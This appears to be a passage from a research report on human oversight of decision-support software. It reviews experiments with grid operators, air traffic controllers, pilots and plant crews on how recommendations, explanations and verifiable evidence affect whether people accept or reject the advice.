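An operator who knows about the joint can immediately discard the split, and one who does not know about it at least has a reason to look at line C's record. But every figure for line C still uses the old limit. The operator also has to trust the software to choose which options to show, because it gives no evidence for the remedies it filters out.

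Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) report in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* that TenneT's GridOptions tool takes this approach. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea experimentally in *Towards the New XAI* and found that participants made more accurate decisions but wrongly rejected slightly more advice.

It is less clear that the software must withhold its own opinion. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. This is a good argument for showing the case against the favoured option, but the software could just as well supply that option.

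### Support before there is a decision to make

Continuous support starts before anything goes wrong. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' system for pilots, the table of nearby airports stays on display throughout the flight and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway. If an engine fails, the pilot selects that emergency type and the highlights change, because a 16-knot crosswind that hardly mattered before may now be critical. This version never recommends an airport. Pilots are supposed to have a fallback in mind already, and the highlights help them keep it up to date.

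From 8:00, the display might show the grid operator the forecast for line A worsening from 97% to 104% and then 112%, along with the room left on the lines around it. The operator has three hours to think about where the power could go and to look up the limit of line C, the obvious place. By 11:00 the operator probably has a plan and can compare any recommendation with it, instead of having to work backwards from the recommendation. The display cannot test the effect of an action, so the operator still needs the simulator for that.

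Highlights also cover only the criteria the designers chose. In one of the pilots' scenarios, Hamburg airport closes and Hanover looks like the best alternative, but other diverted flights are heading there too, and the system does not consider traffic. Zhang reports that pilots with continuous support were more likely to avoid Hanover than pilots with recommendations alone, but less likely than pilots who had only the plain table of data. Even helpful highlights can apparently narrow people's attention. They also take up some of that attention throughout every shift, including on the many days when nothing happens.

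### Showing the limits of safe action

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990 for industrial processes. Designers identify the system's constraints, from its overall purpose down to individual pieces of equipment, and draw them on the screen so operators can see how close the system is to each one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention that Hilliard and colleagues did this kind of analysis for transmission grids, linking equipment to the goals it serves.

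A simple ecological display for the example is a bar that shows how much load moves from line A to line C. At least 12 percentage points must move to bring line A down from 112% to 100%. At most 26 can move before line C, which starts at 74%, reaches its old limit. Any switching action that moves between 12 and 26 points is therefore safe for both lines. The split moves 22 points, and taking line D out moves 14.

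With the correct limit, line C can carry only 90% of what it could before, so the safe range ends at 16. The split is now outside that range, but taking line D out is still inside it. If nobody has updated the limit, the bar wrongly ends at 26, but its end is labelled line C, so an operator who knows about the joint can see that the mark has not moved.

The operator can use the bar to test any switching action that moves load between these two lines, including one the software never suggested. But a single bar cannot represent a real grid. This one cannot even show redispatch, which reduces the load on line A without moving it to line C. A large substation can have millions of possible layouts, each affecting many lines at once, so designers have to choose which limits to draw, and the operator cannot see the rest.

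### Why most explanations do not make checking easier

Many developers try to help operators by adding an explanation to the recommendation, often a list of the inputs that influenced the software most. In the example, the list might be "high wind output in the north; possible failure of line B". Both items are true, but they don't help the operator check whether the split is safe.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI states that there is a way through a maze. A person who wants to check this has to solve the maze, which is slow. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

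Explanations that describe the software's reasoning usually fail this test because the software can reach a bad answer for a plausible reason, as it does with the split, or a good answer for a bad reason. In the second case, the person may wrongly reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch to check it.

An explanation therefore does not need to describe how the software found the answer. Westerbeck and colleagues' optimiser makes random changes to grid layouts and keeps the ones that work best. An accurate account of that process would be a long list of random changes, which would not help an operator. The operator needs a simulation of the resulting power flows, which is unrelated to how the optimiser found the plan.

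Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise when it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would improve to 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time would improve to 55%. These figures don't account for the time spent checking the AI's wrong answers.

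The maze also shows the limits of the argument. A path that hits a wall does not prove that there is no way through. Drawing one path also does little to show which of three exits has the shortest path. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, though people would still have to trust that each path is the shortest. Similarly, grid operators with a good simulator and current data can verify that a plan keeps the lines within their limits, but not that it is the best plan available.

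Fok and Weld collected 29 tests of explanations from published studies. In the five where people could use the explanation to verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it also did better without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and those five tests used mazes, trivia and reading questions.

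Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also want to replace explanation with verification, but by verification they mean systematic testing of an AI's predictions by qualified experts. Such testing can establish how far to rely on a tool in general, but it would not reveal that line C's limit changed this morning.

### The case for plain recommendations

Miller accepts that evaluative support is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and recommends it for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Miller thinks recommendations may work better when people make many decisions. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. Evidence takes time to read, so an operator with two minutes left and another alarm sounding may do better with one good recommendation than with three sets of pros and cons.

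Some problems are also too large for a person to explore, however good the display. Westerbeck and colleagues' optimiser tests tens of thousands of grid layouts a second, and at 20,000 a second it would test 12 million in ten minutes. Operators in Germany have about 45 minutes to find switching measures by hand, and those in Belgium aim to take less than 30. Managing congestion in Germany cost €2.9 billion in 2024, so there is a lot to gain from plans that people would never find. Operators only need to confirm that such a plan is safe and better than their own, not that it is the best of 12 million.

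Operators can sometimes judge plans they could not have produced. Donkiewicz and colleagues presented seven plans from their optimiser to grid operators, and all seven passed a first assessment and a separate, more exact power-flow calculation. This is encouraging, although the researchers selected the plans and the assessment was only preliminary. Westerbeck and colleagues limit their optimiser to 15 minutes, partly to leave operators enough time for this kind of review.

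When no check is possible, a strong track record can still justify following the recommendation. Fok and Weld add that following it remains the right choice even if the recommendation later turns out to be wrong.

Speed is a weaker reason to show only a recommendation if the operator is going to review it anyway. Zhang found that pilots who had only recommendations decided no faster than pilots with continuous support, because reviewing the recommendations used up the time they had saved. A recommendation can also include some evidence without becoming much longer. "Split the substation: line A 90%, line C 96% of a limit last updated in March. Next best: take line D out, 98%" takes a few seconds longer to read than the original message, and it gives an operator who has heard about the joint a reason to stop.

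## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers

Researchers have studied how air traffic controllers respond to software that recommends ways to keep simulated aircraft apart. The controllers direct aircraft at cruising altitude within a block of airspace called a sector. They look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close, usually within 5 nautical miles (9 km) at about the same altitude. They then tell the pilots of one or both aircraft to change heading, altitude or speed, and have to make sure that this does not create a new conflict.

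Most conflicts have several safe solutions. If two aircraft at the same altitude and speed are about to cross at a right angle, the controller can turn either one to pass behind or in front of the other. A controller who rejects one safe solution and uses another may therefore lose little or nothing.

Controllers can also check a proposed turn fairly easily. Several of the experiments used a solution space diagram, an ecological display that draws a ring around the selected aircraft and colours the headings that would lead to a conflict. Controllers can then see whether the recommended heading is outside the coloured zones and therefore avoids a conflict.

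### Advice copied from the controller's own solutions

A controller may reject a safe solution simply because they would have chosen a different one. The MUFASA project tested this with 16 professional controllers by secretly giving them their own solutions as advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) report the experiment in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*. They studied strategic conformance, the match between the system's way of solving a problem and the operator's own.

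The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand while the researchers recorded their solutions. Later they worked through disguised versions of the same traffic with a decision aid. As Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) explain in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, half of the aid's recommendations were replays of the controller's own solutions, and the other half were adequate but different solutions by other participants. The controllers believed all the recommendations came from software.

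The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they rejected their own solutions in almost 25% of cases.

Since the other participants' solutions were also adequate, the match with the controller's own approach seems to affect acceptance separately from whether the advice works. Its effect is harder to separate from the effort of checking. A controller who sees their own solution has already worked through the reasoning and can probably confirm it at a glance, but they may have to work out why a colleague turned the other aircraft. The faster responses could come from the match itself or from easier checking.

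### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn report a follow-up study with 14 Swedish participants: five experienced controllers and nine trainees about to start on-the-job training. They considered whether controllers reject advice because they are inconsistent, because they are biased against advice from a machine, or because the display made the advice hard to understand.

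To measure consistency, Westin and colleagues had all 14 participants resolve the same right-angle conflict four times, mirrored and mixed in with other traffic so that nobody would recognise it. Only three participants, all trainees, turned the same aircraft every time, and eight turned each aircraft twice. Some of those who switched between aircraft were consistent in another way. One always made the same aircraft pass behind the other, while others always made the aircraft they had chosen to turn pass behind, whichever it was. The researchers ended up with four definitions of consistency. Ten participants solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one definition, and everyone did so at least three times.

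This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds. Someone who chose at random between two options would make the same choice at least three times out of four in 62.5% of cases, and each extra definition gives them another chance to count as consistent. The timing also varied. Eight participants always acted within the same 15-second window, but for the other six the window was 22 to 35 seconds, in a scenario where the aircraft would come too close after 104 seconds.

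A replay of what a controller did on one occasion may therefore differ from what they would do on another. The researchers concluded that this inconsistency could account for the 25% of rejections in MUFASA, though they could not show that it did. If a controller rejects a solution on Tuesday that they used on Monday, the rejection is poor evidence that the solution was flawed or that they could not check it.

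To test for bias against machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers before one session that a human controller had made all the recommendations, and before the other that automation had generated them. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so acceptance could hardly differ between the sessions. Two participants agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. A bias against machines may exist, but it did not lead these controllers to reject the advice.

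The nine trainees tested two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the unsafe headings only at the aircraft's current speed, so trainees had to scroll in steps of 10 knots to see those at other speeds. The other showed all speeds at once. Both gave access to the same information, so the main difference was the effort needed to check a recommendation. The trainees said the version with all speeds made it much easier to understand the reasons for a solution, but they accepted the same share of recommendations with both.

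The controllers accepted 26 of the 36 recommendations. They accepted 78% of those based on their own solutions and 67% of those based on a colleague's, a difference of only two recommendations that could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 250 recommendations of each kind to detect a difference of this size reliably.

The researchers told all participants in this experiment that every recommendation would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Trainees who believed this did not need to check whether the advice was safe, yet they rejected more than a quarter of it. They may have wanted a better solution or simply preferred their own.

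### MAHALO: personalised advice and more explanation

The EU-funded MAHALO project examined whether software should solve conflicts the way the controller does or explain its solutions better. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) describes experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses the results of 32. The project's later guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give the number of controllers as 35 in one place and 36 in another.

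Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they supervised software that handled routine traffic and recommended a new heading whenever it detected a conflict. The recommendations came from three sources:

- a personal model of how that controller had solved the same conflict
- a group model trained on the solutions of many controllers
- an optimised model that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to avoid conflicts with as little detour as possible.

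The researchers also varied how much the screen showed. At the lowest level of transparency, controllers saw a line for the new heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a text explanation that included the software's target separation distance. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering every combination of source and transparency in two traffic scenarios.

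The researchers expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice. They found no overall effect of transparency, only a slight trend in the opposite direction. The source of the advice did affect how strongly controllers said they agreed with it, but which source they agreed with most depended on the country and the scenario.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice | No overall difference between sources |
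| Sweden | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

The Italian result for scenario A is a problem for the idea of personalisation. When controllers saw only the heading line, they even rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the advice from their personal model. One likely reason is that the personal models were poor. With too little data to train them, the researchers built each one by looking for patterns in six solutions from that controller. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

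Westin and colleagues think separation distance is the main explanation. Controllers differ in how much room they like to leave between aircraft. In Italy, the optimised advice aimed for about 7 nautical miles, which suited many controllers, but in Sweden it aimed for more than 10. In Swedish scenario B, controllers who saw the full explanation typically changed the separation by 3.2 miles if their usual distance was further from the software's, and by 1.1 miles if it was closer.

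This could also explain why transparency did not increase acceptance. When an explanation gives the target distance, controllers can see immediately whether they disagree with it. Those who prefer a similar distance can accept the advice with more confidence, and the others have a clear reason to change it.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by dividing the controllers into groups of seven or nine after the experiment. There were 84 comparisons between these groups, covering seven measures, three levels of transparency and four combinations of country and scenario. Eleven were statistically significant, where chance would produce about four, and one of the eleven went in the opposite direction. The optimised advice also differed in timing. It came early in Italy, but in Sweden it came later than most of the personal advice, so Swedish controllers may already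 have had their own plan when they saw it.

MAHALO is also an imperfect test of rejection. The Italian controllers could change the advice but had no button to reject it, and many controllers changed the heading by a few degrees before accepting it. Such a small change suggests that the controller understood the advice well enough to improve it, at least by their own standards.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing, and most useful when the controller and the system disagree. But controllers do not know beforehand whether the system is right. The experiments did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so they cannot show whether the explanations would have helped controllers catch it. The guidelines' warning that better understanding can reduce acceptance is more convincing, since a controller who understands bad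 advice should reject it.

### Controllers who asked for advice when they wanted it

*Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, examines a 2012 NASA simulation in which controllers could ask a tool for a solution and then accept, change or reject it, or could ignore the tool. In the European experiments, recommendations appeared whether or not the controller wanted one. Five people worked as radar controllers in the NASA simulation, with about 50% more traffic than normal. Half of the aircraft could receive instructions as digital messages, and controllers had to radio the pilots of the others.

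The software displayed conflicts to controllers 1,073 times, and they asked for a solution in 22% of these cases. They most often asked with eight or nine minutes left before the aircraft would come too close, and rarely with less than four. The tool's designers had intended it for this kind of early planning. Use ranged from 6% of conflicts in one sector to 34% in another, but each sector had only one controller, so personal habits cannot be separated from differences in traffic.

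Of the 258 solutions that Homola and colleagues analysed, the controllers rejected 140, or 54%. They rejected more of them when the solution would have taken more work to carry out, or when the conflict was less clearly their responsibility:

| | Rejected | Rejected in the opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| Solution required a radio call instead of a digital message | 74% | 47% |
| Another controller was responsible for the aircraft | 75% | 51% |
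| Conflict would happen outside the controller's own sector | 67% | 45% |

None of these differences is obviously related to whether the controller could check the solution. For example, a turn takes longer to arrange when the controller has to radio it to the pilot, but it is no harder to verify.

The controllers did not seem to distrust the tool. They rated their confidence in its solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, with no rating below 4. Two named it their favourite tool and the other three their second favourite. They also kept using it at a steady rate through all six runs, which would be strange if they thought more than half of its advice was bad.

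Homola and colleagues watched recordings of all 140 rejections to see what controllers did next. Most often they asked for a solution that moved the other aircraft. In many other cases they changed the aircraft's altitude after the software had proposed a sideways detour. The researchers suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", using the tool to learn how a possible route would interact with other traffic. A controller who asks for a solution for each aircraft and picks the better one rejects half the advice, even after using both solutions to decide.

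This simulation provides little evidence about safety. Aircraft came too close 15 times, and someone had tried the tool in only two of these cases. One attempt came less than a minute before the aircraft lost separation, far too late for a tool meant for early planning. In the other case, the software found no solution.

### The FAA's test of ranked solutions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested a similar tool with 12 controllers from several centres, in sectors they had never worked (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*). Without the tool, controllers already had software that predicted conflicts and menus that used colour to show which altitudes, headings and speeds were free of conflict. The tool added recommended solutions and could rank them, so the experiment compared having information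 for checking one's own ideas with having the same kind of information plus a recommendation.

Controllers worked in pairs. A radar controller talked to the pilots, and an associate helped with planning and coordination between sectors. In some runs neither controller had the recommendations, in others only the associate did, and in the rest both did. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose from a third of the sector's normal alert level to one and a half times that level.

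Recommendations appeared in the menus that opened when controllers clicked on an aircraft's altitude, heading or speed. Radar controllers opened these menus 27 times per run with the recommendations available and 18 times without them. Associates opened them 33 times with recommendations and 21 times without, and spent longer on each menu, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.0. Both groups used the menus mostly for altitude, and about three-quarters of the time no conflict warning was showing for the aircraft when they opened one. Hah and colleagues did not analyse how often controllers followed the advice, so these figures measure only their interest in it.

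The recommendations did not significantly change controllers' self-reported workload or the time and distance that aircraft flew, but controllers did resolve conflicts earlier. The researchers had first run the traffic without anyone controlling it to identify the pairs of aircraft that would come too close. They found 26 pairs and tracked what happened to them.

| | No recommendations | Associate only | Both controllers |
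|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that triggered an alert for passing within 6 miles in under 6 minutes | 62% | 24% | 23% |
| Average time left when the controller acted | 6.4 min | 9.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Losses of separation that controllers caused, all traffic | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The large fall in late alerts is the best evidence in these experiments that recommendations can help controllers. There were too few actual losses of separation to support a conclusion. It is also unclear whether controllers acted earlier because they followed the recommendations or because they used the extra information in the menus to find their own solutions.

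The controllers rated the tool useful, and 11 of the 12 wanted at least one member of the pair to have it. They also thought that too many of its solutions were unacceptable. Controllers normally put eastbound flights at odd-numbered altitudes (in thousands of feet) and westbound flights at even-numbered ones, but the software did not account for this when ranking its solutions. In one recorded case, a controller was able to check the top-ranked altitude, saw that it was wrong for the aircraft's direction, and chose another. The researchers estimate that this took about 20 seconds longer than accepting a correct recommendation would have.

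Controllers also disliked solutions that turned one aircraft in front of another. Such a turn can be safe, but that depends on exactly how far along its route each aircraft will be when one crosses the other's path. Hah and colleagues suggest that controllers may be worse at estimating this than at estimating an aircraft's position to the side of its route, and note that the software's predictions have the same weakness. If so, controllers were avoiding solutions they could not confidently verify. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the explanation in this report's title, but the researchers inferred it from comments made after the experiment and did not test it. The controllers may equally have followed a habit of turning aircraft behind crossing traffic, which leaves a safer situation if they then become busy with something else.

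### Testing whether verification matters

Unlike a working control room, a simulator lets researchers repeat the same conflict, disguise the source of advice and find out what would have happened if nobody had acted. Researchers could also use recommendations they know to be good or bad and count how often controllers accept and reject each kind, but none of these experiments counted all four outcomes.

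A mistake in a simulator also harms nobody, so *L* in the cost model is close to zero and accepting advice unchecked may be sensible. That could be why the experienced controllers in the MUFASA follow-up accepted almost all the advice. With real passengers, they might have checked more carefully and rejected more.

The participants had little time to get used to the tools. All 12 controllers in the FAA test said they needed more training, and their workload ratings were still falling from one test day to the next. Each controller in MAHALO received only 18 recommendations across three kinds of advice, far too few to learn how reliable the software was. The results therefore mostly reflect first impressions.

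To isolate the effect of verification, researchers would need to give controllers the same mix of right and wrong recommendations with and without a quick way to check them. They would also need to ask for each controller's own plan before showing the recommendation, to see whether controllers who rejected the advice already disagreed with it. If controllers reject advice because they cannot verify it, a quick check should lead them to accept more of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice.

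The trainees' two displays and MAHALO's levels of transparency are partial versions of this test, and better information did not lead controllers to accept more advice overall in either experiment. This is some evidence against the explanation in the report's title, but the advice in both experiments was already easy to check. When shown a colleague's solution, trainees typically took 10 to 13 seconds to respond. A controller can judge a heading in that time, whereas a grid operator has to simulate the effects of a switching plan and a security analyst has to investigate an alert.

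## Experiments comparing recommendations, explanations and evidence

A new route for a whole flight takes longer to check than a single turn, because it has to avoid storms that will have moved by the time the aircraft reaches them. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) used route planning to study what happens when software suggests a solution before people have looked for one themselves.

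### Drawing a route or receiving one

Thirty airline pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases with one of three versions of the planning software, ten pilots to a version. All the versions showed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the flight time and fuel for any route. They differed in where the routes came from:

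- With the first version, pilots had to sketch every route themselves by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- With the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the software for the shortest route within those limits.
- With the third, they had both of these tools, and the software also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

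Every pilot could therefore look at the same evidence. The most important case was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The researchers chose it because the software's suggestion was bad. The software treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow together, when a western route was better.

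| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: chose the software's bad route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Portland to Northbrook: chose the software's route, close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: chose the faster way round a storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Automatic suggestions may have drawn more pilots into the bad decision, but the difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance. How the pilots came to accept the bad route is more informative. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several rejected the western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then chose the recommended eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms beside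 it grew. These pilots did a fair amount of checking, but they judged the alternative more harshly than the recommendation. One later told the researchers that the western route would have been preferable.

The Portland case shows how sketching can lead people to check a route without meaning to. Partway through the flight, the pilot had to choose between staying north of a storm and turning towards the destination. Pilots who were sketching zoomed in to pick the next leg and saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm. Six of the ten stayed further north. Most of the other pilots looked at the software's finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine, and accepted it. Both routes were reasonable, but the pilots who accepted the software's route had given less thought to the chance that the forecast was wrong.

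Sketching had disadvantages too. On the flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of the storm into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketching pilot went round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another independently chose the same bad route as the software, by picking each leg separately and never comparing the two directions.

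Whether it is better to withhold suggestions therefore depends on how often they are bad and how bad they are. One of the four automatic suggestions in this experiment was bad. If only one in a thousand were bad, the fuel pilots waste by finding their own routes would matter much more.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results for the same three designs from the 30 pilots and from 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and reroute flights from the ground. Brittleness is software's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate, and the usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. Smith concludes that this safeguard is weaker than it looks, because an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. By the time they review the suggestion, they are no longer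 judging the problem independently.

### Recommendations, continuous support and both together

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable experiment three decades later, with 32 professional pilots choosing where to land after an emergency. Each pilot used one of four versions of the support software in a flight simulator, with eight pilots per version. The first version showed only a plain table of nearby airports. The second recommended up to three of them. The third gave continuous support through highlights, and the fourth combined these highlights with recommendations when an emergency occurred.

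The recommendation was poor in the Hamburg scenario, where the software ranked Hanover first without considering traffic. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of capacity.

| Pilots out of eight | Plain table | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

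The increase from one pilot to six is unlikely to be due to chance, so recommendations probably led pilots to overlook the traffic. With only eight pilots in each group, however, the differences between the three AI versions (six, four and three pilots) could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a poor recommendation can make specialists decide worse than they would with a plain table, but weak evidence that continuous support is less harmful.

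The second row of the table is a better measure of oversight, because three pilots avoided Hanover for unrelated reasons, such as Berlin being closer. By this measure, pilots with both kinds of support did as well as those with the plain table, possibly because they already understood their surroundings when the recommendations appeared. Of the eight pilots who had only recommendations, three ignored them at first and looked for their own options. These three included the only two in the group who thought of the traffic. The numbers are tiny, but they fit what Layton and colleagues saw in the sketching pilots.

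Continuous support can also steer people. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, and the software highlighted this in red. Pilots with the plain table saw the same information and either dismissed it briefly or did not mention it. Many of those with highlights found the red hard to ignore, although they too considered the wet runway harmless. The designers had chosen the threshold for turning a cell red, and in this scenario that choice was enough to make Hanover look better than Berlin.

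Pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations. When the software did not recommend the airport they favoured, some relaxed or removed criteria until it did, then took the new recommendation as confirmation. Removing an unimportant criterion makes sense, but the new recommendation is not independent evidence for the pilot's choice if the pilot changed the criteria to produce it.

Acceptance rates can be misleading, as the medical emergency shows. A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommends Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist this, because four pilots who helped prepare the study had said they would stay in Europe and go to Faro or back to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who saw no recommendation or highlights. Fourteen said they would normally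 prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. A log would have recorded near-total acceptance of the software's advice, even though the advice had hardly affected the decision.

One weakness of the study is that all pilots met the scenarios in the same order, starting with an engine failure meant to build trust in the software. By the Hamburg scenario, the software had made two good recommendations and no bad ones, which probably made Hanover more tempting. That record is realistic, since most real recommendations would be good, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about pilots who have already seen the software fail. The measure of decision quality also depends on one overlooked factor in one scenario.

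### Experiments in process control

When an industrial process deviates from normal, plant operators have to work out why and which settings to change. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 47 participants handled disturbances in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI support and some without. The AI support detected deviations and recommended specific settings, using a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, together with a program that had learned by trial and error. Participants could also follow on-screen procedures.

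Participants with the AI support performed better and reported a lower workload. The effect on situation awareness, which is how well people understand what is happening and what will happen next, is less clear. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but its introduction describes reduced situation awareness and over-reliance on the system as risks. One reason could be that the researchers measured situation awareness through both participants' own ratings and questions during the task, and people who feel well informed may still give wrong answers.

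Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others, in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Decision support cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Both experiments are evidence that such support can help, at least when its advice is good. But they compared support with no support, so they cannot show whether a recommendation works better than the evidence behind it.

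*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that varied the information given to licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete nuclear control room. The automation acted by itself instead of making recommendations, so the experiments test decision support only indirectly, but the crews still had to judge whether the automation was doing the right thing.

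In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual parts of the plant. It included controllers, protection functions and interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of equipment settings. Such automation often works out of sight, and an operator may not know why a valve has moved. In the transparent version, the screen showed the automation's activity beside the relevant component, and crews also got separate displays and spoken messages about that activity.

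van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, summarise the detailed results. With the transparent version, crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals. They also found the task less complex. Their ratings of their own situation awareness improved in the second experiment but not in the first. The messages in the first had covered only which equipment had failed, whereas some of those in the second also gave the reason.

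The third experiment produced no such benefits. The automation carried out whole procedures, including a cold start-up of the plant, while operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Extra displays listed the current step, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. The researchers found no improvement in situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or self-rated performance. The displays seem to have made some things worse, because operators detected fewer process deviations and verified system information less often.

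One explanation is that the operators followed the automation's list of its own actions when they should have been looking at the plant. If so, an account of what the software is doing can replace verification instead of helping with it. But the third experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and how the displays presented it, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should not assume that transparency that works for automation of individual components will also work for automation that carries out procedures.

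### What reviews of transparency found

The nuclear experiments are among 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, all published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Nine of the 17 came from military research, mostly on unmanned aircraft and support for ground troops. The review concludes that transparency tends to improve situation awareness and performance without increasing workload, but the results vary a lot. Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others no effect.

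Six of the experiments resemble decision support, because participants had to respond to the software's proposals. In two similar experiments, participants managed unmanned vehicles defending a base, and the software proposed plans that were sometimes wrong. In the first, participants accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones when the screen showed more of the software's reasoning. Participants in the second also responded correctly more often. The MAHALO experiments did not test for this improvement, which one would hope for from better verification.

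The review does not list either of these two experiments as using specialists. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-specialists. The only professional operators in the review are the nuclear crews and a group of airline pilots who checked recommended diversions from the ground. Two further studies used car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

It is also unclear what "more transparency" means from one experiment to the next. Eight of the 17 studies used the same three-level model. At level 1 the display shows the system's current state and plan, at level 2 its reasoning, and at level 3 the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examined attempts to validate this model and found that different experiments assigned the same kind of information to different levels.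 Performance did not always improve from one level to the next, and the effects on trust sometimes appeared only in particular parts of an experiment. The paper judged it premature to accept the model as validated.

The levels also don't reflect how easily someone could check the information. "Expected arrival in 12 minutes" is level 3 whether or not the operator can confirm it.

Some newer evidence comes from specialists. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 ship navigators interpreted information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. To oversee such a system, a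 navigator has to understand its planned manoeuvre and also notice when that manoeuvre is wrong.

### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation should help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues describe the results of earlier controlled studies as mixed and note that explanations often increase blind trust, even among subject experts. This agrees with the tests that Fok and Weld collected. Vasconcelos found conditions in which explanations reduce overreliance, but Zhang and colleagues question how often real tasks meet them.

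Other additions to a recommendation have worked better. Showing the software's confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it. The confidence figures must be accurate, which is hard to achieve because software can report high confidence when it is wrong. Researchers have also tried to make people think before they see or accept the advice, by asking for their own decision first or imposing a delay. These methods reduce overreliance, but people dislike them and get no help from the software while working out their first answer. An operator with two minutes left may not have time for a delay.

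Almost all of this research used lay people and simple, artificial tasks. The diversion study involved pilots, and 17 of them asked what the software's figures included, for example whether the time to the airport included the approach, or whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. Only three wondered why the software had recommended a particular airport. The answers about the figures would help pilots compare them with their own, and designers could often give each answer in a few words in the column heading.

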